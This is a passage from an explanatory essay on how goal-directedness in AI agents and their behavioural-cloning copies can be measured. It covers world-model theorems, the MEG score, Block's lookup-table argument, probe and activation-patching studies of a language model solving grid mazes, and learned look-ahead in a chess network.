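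The theorem applies however the agent was trained, so it applies to copies. If a demonstrator chooses well under all of these changes and a copy matches it, the copy's policy must contain the same causal model. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor can't make random decisions to see what happens, so they need to know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another. A medical AI needs a similarly accurate model to do this as well as the doctor.

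The frozen copy on the ice has no such model. It would go right for every value of *m*, so we can't infer anything about *q* from its choices. More recordings of the same kind wouldn't have helped it, because a mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that wants the right-hand square would have made exactly the same turns. More generally, Richens and Everitt point out that a learner usually can't work out which variable causes which from even unlimited data from one environment, unless it makes further assumptions or also has data from altered environments. A demonstrator's recordings are therefore much more useful to a copy if they cover several worlds.

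The theorem does not show that a copy must perform the same computations as its demonstrator. It is about the information in a policy, and a huge table listing the right choice for every possible change would contain that information without doing any planning. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term "world model" surprisingly ambiguous and notes that even a policy can be seen as implicitly containing a model of the world. The tic-tac-toe player that looks up its moves could have a model in this weak sense.

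The set of changes also has to be very large, covering every relevant variable in the environment. And the proof assumes that the agent's action doesn't affect the parts of the environment its utility depends on. This excludes the icy grid, where the mouse's choice affects its position and therefore whether it gets the cheese. Richens and Everitt expect the results to extend to such tasks, since they use the assumption mainly to simplify the proofs.

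*General agents contain world models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about tasks with several steps, where the agent has to do well at many different goals instead of in many altered environments. If the agent has low regret on a diverse enough set of simple goals, it must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, which an observer can recover from its policy and its goals. This complements inverse reinforcement learning, in which the observer tries to recover the goal from the policy and a model of the world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to environments that are partly random and that the agent sees only in part. These results could apply to a copy of a robot that carries out many different instructions, but not to a copy that only ever goes to the cheese, because it has never shown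 that it can pursue anything else.

These theorems describe what a copy must have learned if it adapts well, but there is little evidence on whether trained copies do adapt well. Richens and Everitt cite a 2022 experiment by Li and colleagues on a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When the experimenters altered the network's internal representation of the board, its predictions changed to fit the altered board, even for positions unlike any in its training data. The network had evidently learned more than which moves tend to follow which. But legal moves aren't necessarily good moves, so the experiment isn't evidence that the network had learned to pursue a goal.

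A more direct experiment would record a demonstrator in several worlds, train a copy on some of the recordings, and test both in the remaining worlds with the same information about what had changed. The icy grid shows how such a copy might fail. Suppose the copy is trained on recordings of the cheese-seeking planner in the first three worlds of the table, and is always told where the cheese is likely to be and how slippery the floor is. The rule "go right in the original world and left if anything has changed" fits those recordings perfectly. In the fourth world, where both things have changed, a copy following this rule goes left while the planner goes right. The copy's joint MEG over the four worlds is then 0.52 nats, compared with 2.77 for the planner.

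## Is it a defect that the scores ignore what is inside the copy?

A copy could behave exactly like its demonstrator in every environment an experimenter can set up and still work quite differently inside. The mouse might plan a route to the cheese while the program looks up each turn in a table. MEG and the agents-versus-devices test would give them equal scores. Whether that is a fault depends on whether a score is supposed to measure how well a goal predicts behaviour, or to measure something inside the system for which good predictions are only indirect evidence.

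### Dennett and Block's table

For Dennett, equal scores are correct. If "it wants the cheese" predicts the program's turns as well as it predicts the mouse's, both have the goal, because having a goal amounts to being predictable in this way. The insides can still explain why the prediction works. In *True Believers*, Dennett says that once the intentional stance works for something, we try to interpret some of its inner states as representations, but whether it has beliefs and desires doesn't depend on that interpretation.

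In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine meant to show that two systems can behave the same way but process information very differently. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation of a certain length, say an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and prints the next line. It would talk as sensibly as a person, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, because the programmers did all the thinking before the conversation began.

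Block was attacking a theory of intelligence, but his argument also applies to theories of goals. The tic-tac-toe player that looks up its moves and a program that stores the mouse's turns are both small versions of the same machine.

Dennett replied in *Can Machines Think?* (1985) that nobody could build Block's machine. If each remark in a conversation has only ten sensible replies, a conversation of 100 remarks has 10¹⁰⁰ versions, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Any real system that could talk sensibly about whatever came up would need a more efficient way to produce its answers, and Dennett was willing to call such a system a thinker. Block had anticipated the point about size. He was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and he thought such a claim has to hold for any machine we can coherently describe, including one too big to build.

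Dennett's reply applies only to tasks with a lot of variety, because only in those is the size of the table a good reason to trust behaviour. Go has something like 10³⁶⁰ possible games, so no table of games could play it. But a table for the corridor needs two rows, and one for CliffWorld needs 40. MEG's published experiments all used a world of that size. Even in a huge world, a short list of moves can replace a planner that always starts in the same place and never meets anything unexpected.

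The agents-versus-devices test accounts for the size of a table, but it can still classify a table as an agent. Suppose a maze has 41 squares, with four moves available everywhere and one best move towards the goal from each of the other 40 squares. A system makes the best move from all 40. If all tables are equally likely beforehand, the negative log probability of this record is 40 × ln 4, or 55.5 nats, under the table hypothesis. Under the goal hypothesis it is 7.4 nats, which covers both identifying the right square and not knowing the error rate. The odds in favour of "agent" are more than 10²⁰ to 1, even if the system really is a table with 40 rows. This classification is a mistake by Block's standard but correct by Dennett's, since an observer who knows the goal can predict all 40 moves from that one fact.

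### What is the score evidence of?

MacDermott and colleagues base their definition of goal-directedness on Dennett's, but when they discuss MEG's limitations, they describe the score as evidence of goal-directedness, which suggests there is more to find out. They also think looking inside a system could have advantages. If researchers could reverse-engineer the algorithms in a neural network, they might learn which variables the network is pursuing, and their answer might still hold when conditions change. In 2024 they considered this an ambitious project in its infancy and thought behaviour was easier to work with.

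If the score is only evidence of goal-directedness, a copy and its demonstrator can have the same score and still warrant different conclusions, just as two patients can have the same temperature when only one has an infection.

However, it isn't obvious what the score is evidence of. It could be evidence of untested behaviour, such as what the mouse would do on ice. In that case, a copy that matches the mouse in every altered environment deserves the same conclusion, because there is no further behaviour in which they could differ. The two could deserve different conclusions only if the score is evidence of an inner process, such as planning.

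Suppose an observer thinks a program is equally likely to be a planner or a table, and that both would produce exactly the same turns. Watching more runs would not change those odds. But suppose nine out of ten planners and one out of ten tables would pass some test of their insides. If the program passes, the probability that it is a planner rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Ignoring the insides is therefore a defect if someone wants to use the score to answer questions such as whether a program is a planner, but not if they only need to predict its next turn.

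### The case against any objective measure

Rajcic and Søgaard think that neither a system's behaviour nor its internals can provide an objective measure of goal-directedness. On their reading of Dennett, several descriptions of a system's goals can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context, so a score measures only the relation between a system and the framework someone used to describe it. This goes further than Dennett, who holds that even though there may be many ways to describe a mouse, how well each one predicts is an objective fact.

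Rajcic and Søgaard use cases such as the grid without cheese and the stone that craves it to argue that MEG's definition is too permissive, because it would count a system as directed towards anything outside its influence. This objection is fair against the idea that a system has a goal whenever the goal predicts its behaviour well, since a mouse wandering at random does what we would expect from a cheese-seeker in a world without cheese. But it doesn't apply to MEG's formula, which gives zero in these cases, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that MEG may already deal with the stone.

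MEG can wrongly score the stone as goal-directed if the observer is mistaken about what it can do. Suppose the cheese is one square to the left, and the observer thinks the stone can move left, right, up or down or stay where it is, though it always stays. The unsigned MEG for getting the cheese is then ln 5 − ln 4, or 0.22, because the stone avoids the cheese more reliably than chance would. Its score for staying put is the maximum, ln 5, or 1.61. Both scores drop to zero once the observer corrects the model so that no action moves the stone. The result does depend on the model, as Rajcic and Søgaard say, but the observer's first model is false. Their argument is stronger when the observer has to choose between "it wants this piece of cheese" and "it wants any food", which is a harder problem.

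They also have two objections to looking inside a system. Different systems can implement the same goal in different ways, so what a researcher finds in one may be missing from another. And part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse that has learned to look for cheese may only be aware of looking for something yellow.

Rajcic and Søgaard tested the idea that goals leave a recognisable mark. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two simple classification tasks, then trained other classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Once there was enough data for a reliable result, these classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, though they admit that the choice of classifier might explain the result.

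Goals are especially hard to read from raw weights. Renumbering the hidden units in a network makes its list of weights look quite different without changing anything the network computes. Anyone could tell the two kinds of network apart by running them on a few examples, so the experiment shows that a goal can be hard to read from weights, not that it has no objective basis. Renumbering also creates a problem for the view that insides matter, because nobody would say that the renumbered copy has a different goal. Anyone who wants an internal measure has to explain which internal differences count.

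The demonstrator might also fail a test of what is inside it. Rajcic and Søgaard cite a 2024 study of mice which, as they describe it, found that brain activity tracked the animals' progress through a task rather than a particular goal. If we required an explicit representation of the cheese, the real mouse might not qualify either. Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to watch systems in realistic simulations and look for features such as persistence, without first defining a goal. We might well learn more that way than from a corridor, but an exact copy would behave just like its demonstrator in the simulation too.

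### A ratio for policies and a classifier for activations

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose one measure that ignores what is inside the system and a related one that uses it. The first compares two ways to generate a policy. One picks a random action for every state. The other assigns a random reward to every transition between states, then finds a policy that is optimal for those rewards. A policy's goal-directedness is the probability that the reward-based method generates it divided by the probability that the other method does.

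For example, suppose a mouse starts in a room with one exit. It can stay there for good, or go into a hall and settle in one of three other rooms. A policy combines a choice in the first room with a choice in the hall, so there are six policies, and the random method gives each a probability of 1/6. If each of the four rooms has a random reward, and the mouse is patient enough to ignore the walk, each room is best a quarter of the time. Each of the three policies that leave therefore has a probability of 1/4 and a ratio of 1.5. The three policies that stay share the remaining quarter, so each has a probability of 1/12 and a ratio of 0.5.

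The ratio is high for policies that are optimal under many different rewards, so we can't use it to work out which room the mouse wants. It also counts the choice in the hall even if the mouse never goes there, so an exact copy has to match its demonstrator in every state, not just the ones they reach. If the two do match in every state, their ratios are equal whatever is inside them.

In larger environments, Xu and Rivera estimate the ratio by training a classifier to predict which method produced a policy. If it gives the reward-based method a probability of *p*, the ratio is *p*/(1 − *p*), so a probability of 0.6 gives a ratio of 1.5. They tried this on 10,000 random environments, each with ten states and four actions. The most useful feature was whether a policy stays in the same state, and the next was how many other states it can reach. As in the example, policies that stay put tended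 to get lower ratings. They also describe a version in which only a few transitions have rewards, which is meant to favour policies that look further ahead.

The version for language models replaces the policy with **activations**, the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. Xu and Rivera further trained copies of LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on worked solutions to maths problems. Some copies learned from every token (word piece) in a solution, and others from only one token or ten. By analogy with rewards, they called the first kind of training dense and the second sparse. They trained a classifier to tell sparse from dense using the activations, then tested it on models trained on a different set of maths problems. On average, its sparsity ratings were highest for the one-token models, lower for the ten-token models and lowest for the dense ones.

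This classifier could separate two models that always write the same text, which no behavioural score can do. But it isn't clear that the difference it detects has anything to do with goals. Both kinds of training reward the model for predicting recorded text, so both are behavioural cloning. They differ only in how much of each recording counts in training, and that alone doesn't seem enough to give a model a goal.

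The classifier did detect something that carried over to another dataset, perhaps how far the training had moved the weights. Xu and Rivera don't test whether the sparse models plan further ahead or pursue any outcome more persistently. They also describe the training inconsistently. They say the tokens were chosen at random, but the code they describe takes the last ones. The difference could matter because the end of a worked solution usually contains the answer.

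By this analogy, cloning the mouse's behavior would be the dense case, because every recorded turn counts, and learning from cheese would be the sparse case. If a classifier rated the copy lower than the mouse, the difference might therefore reflect only how each had learned, which we already knew.

### A map inside a language model

Arghal and colleagues, whose language model made detours to a useless key, looked inside the model for what a goal-directed system would need. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a grid drawn in text and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from completely open to maze-like. The model made ten attempts on each of 300 grids. Each attempt was limited to one and a half times as many moves as the shortest route.

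The model made fewer optimal moves when grids were larger or had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model didn't seem to depend on accidental features of the layout. When it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. But when two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, it picked up the key in 67 percent of runs.

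The team then trained **probes**, small classifiers that predict a fact from the model's activations. One probe produced a map by estimating what was in each square (a wall, open space, the goal or the model's own position). It was right about 70 percent of the time, and at best 75.7 percent, on 11-by-11 grids, where a simpler linear probe reached only 39.1 percent. The maps were blurred and often marked several neighbouring squares as the goal, but the square rated most likely to be the goal was on average less than two steps from the real one.

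With this map, the researchers could check whether a bad move would have been a good one in the grid as the model seemed to represent it. Averaged over the grid sizes, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were optimal in the decoded one. A behavioural score leaves out this kind of information. A system that represents the grid incorrectly and one that isn't directed at the goal might make the same mistakes, but a better description of the grid would help only the first.

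The figure needs some caution, because a move that is wrong on one map will often be right on another by chance. Slightly more of the model's moves were also optimal in the real grid (about 87 percent) than in the decoded one (82.5 percent). The team attributes this gap to choosing a single square for the goal when the decoded map was blurred. When they allowed several candidate squares, more moves were optimal in the decoded maps than in the real grid. Part of that gain is automatic, since more candidates make more moves count as optimal.

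Arghal and colleagues used another probe to try to recover the model's next ten moves. After the model had written out its reasoning, the probe got the next move right 66 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent before the reasoning and 25 percent for guessing. It was best at getting all of the next five moves right before the reasoning, at 7.3 percent, compared with about 0.1 percent for guessing. Accuracy in recovering the map fell from 75 percent before the reasoning to 60 percent after it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the activations from a broad picture of the grid towards the next move.

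The team concludes that the results are consistent with seeing the model as goal-directed, and that behavioural tests aren't enough to show how a system represents and pursues its goals. The main gap is causal, because a probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it to choose a move. Its presence isn't very surprising, since the whole grid is in the prompt. When the team replaced activations with ones from a grid where the goal or the model's position was different, the moves changed only if all layers were replaced at once.

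### Do copies of planners learn to plan?

Nobody trained GPT-OSS-20B to copy a grid planner, so those results don't show what a planner's copy would contain. The chess program Leela Chess Zero provides more direct evidence. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The network's policy, which proposes moves, learns from the results of these searches. The policy is therefore a copy of a planner, but it chooses a move in one pass, without searching.

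Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether a chess network looks ahead internally. They used 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker one didn't. In each, the player makes a move, the opponent replies, and the player moves again. They looked for signs that the player's second move already affected the network's choice of the first.

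The network processes each square of the board separately and passes information between squares through attention heads. In one test, the team made a small change to the board, recorded the network's activations, and inserted one square's activations into the network while it processed the original puzzle. Arghal and colleagues also tried this method, called activation patching.

| Test | Effect | Comparison |
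|---|---|---|
| Patch the square where the player's second move lands | The log-odds of the correct first move fell by 1.88 on average, as from 50% to 13% | 0.55 for the most important of the other squares |
| Remove one attention link, from that square to the first move's square | The log-odds fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles | Removing all 4,095 other links in the same head had a much smaller effect |
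| Block attention to that square in heads that follow the moving piece's legal moves | The log-odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles | Little effect from heads for other pieces |
| Predict the player's second move with a probe | 92% accuracy | 15% for a network with random weights |

The patching tests are stronger evidence than a probe alone, because they show that the network's choice depends on information about a future move. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) identified more attention heads in the same network that are involved in look-ahead. So a system that learns by copying a planner can come to do some of what the planner does, and doesn't have to become a list of positions and replies like the table in Block's argument.

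Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that they found look-ahead along a single line of play and didn't test whether the network compares several lines, as a search does. They also chose difficult positions where look-ahead was likely, so the network may play most positions by simpler rules. Copying may not fully explain the look-ahead, because the same network also learns from game results to predict who will win, and the two tasks share most of its layers.

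Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that look-ahead inside the network doesn't always determine its move. They worked out which move the network would choose if its processing stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which stopping at an earlier layer would have given the correct move but the final output was different. Of these puzzles, 45.6 percent end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two. The patching and probing tests gave similar results on forgotten and solved puzzles, so the look-ahead was still working in the forgotten ones.

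The correct move in these puzzles was usually a forcing one, such as a check or a capture, and 87 percent of the solutions involved a sacrifice. The network chose a quiet move instead in 68 percent of cases. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play, which is sensible in most games. They tested this by shifting the activations to put less weight on the opponent's threats, and the network then solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles.

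The planner that the network learns from would have got these positions right. When the team ran the search used in training, it gave the correct move an average of 93.1 percent of its visits, and the policy learns to match those visits. In one of the forgotten puzzles, the network gave the correct move a probability of 5.8 percent. If the search was as confident there as on average, the copy's extra cloning loss in that position is at least 2.4 nats. Positions like this probably never came up in training, so the error would hardly have affected the loss that training minimised.

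The network isn't an exact copy, then, and in these puzzles behaviour alone distinguishes it from its demonstrator. The puzzles also show how a score based on the network's internals could mislead. An observer who found working look-ahead and took it as proof that the network was pursuing a win would predict the wrong move, whereas MEG would count the move actually played. But that observer would also have discovered an ability that didn't show in the network's moves and that a small change to the activations brought out.

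### Utilities over hidden states

In future work, MacDermott and colleagues hope to bring some of this into MEG by scoring neural networks with utility functions that take the network's hidden states (its internal activations) as inputs. An observer could then ask whether a system acts as if it wanted to bring about a certain state in itself. These states would have to come after a decision, because the score is zero for anything the decision can't influence.

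A score based on utility functions over a program's hidden state could differ between two programs that behave identically. Suppose both go towards the cheese with probability 0.8. After each run, the first has a unit that is on if it reached the cheese, while the second stores only which way it turned. A utility function over the first program's unit can assign higher utility to reaching the cheese, so that program scores 0.19. The second program goes left half the time, so no utility function over its hidden state predicts its turns better than chance, and it scores zero.

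But this difference comes from what the programs register afterwards, and they may have chosen their turns in the same way. If an engineer connected a cheese detector to the second program, its score would rise to 0.19 even if the detector affected nothing else. Trivial goals could also return if the hidden state includes both the smell and the turn, because a utility function could then reward whatever the program tends to do.

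To avoid this, the observer would have to leave out hidden states that merely record an action and check that the remaining ones influence what the system does next. One way to check is by patching. If an experimenter changed the unit for "cheese reached" partway through a longer task and the program then stopped searching, that would be some evidence that the program used the unit to pursue the cheese.
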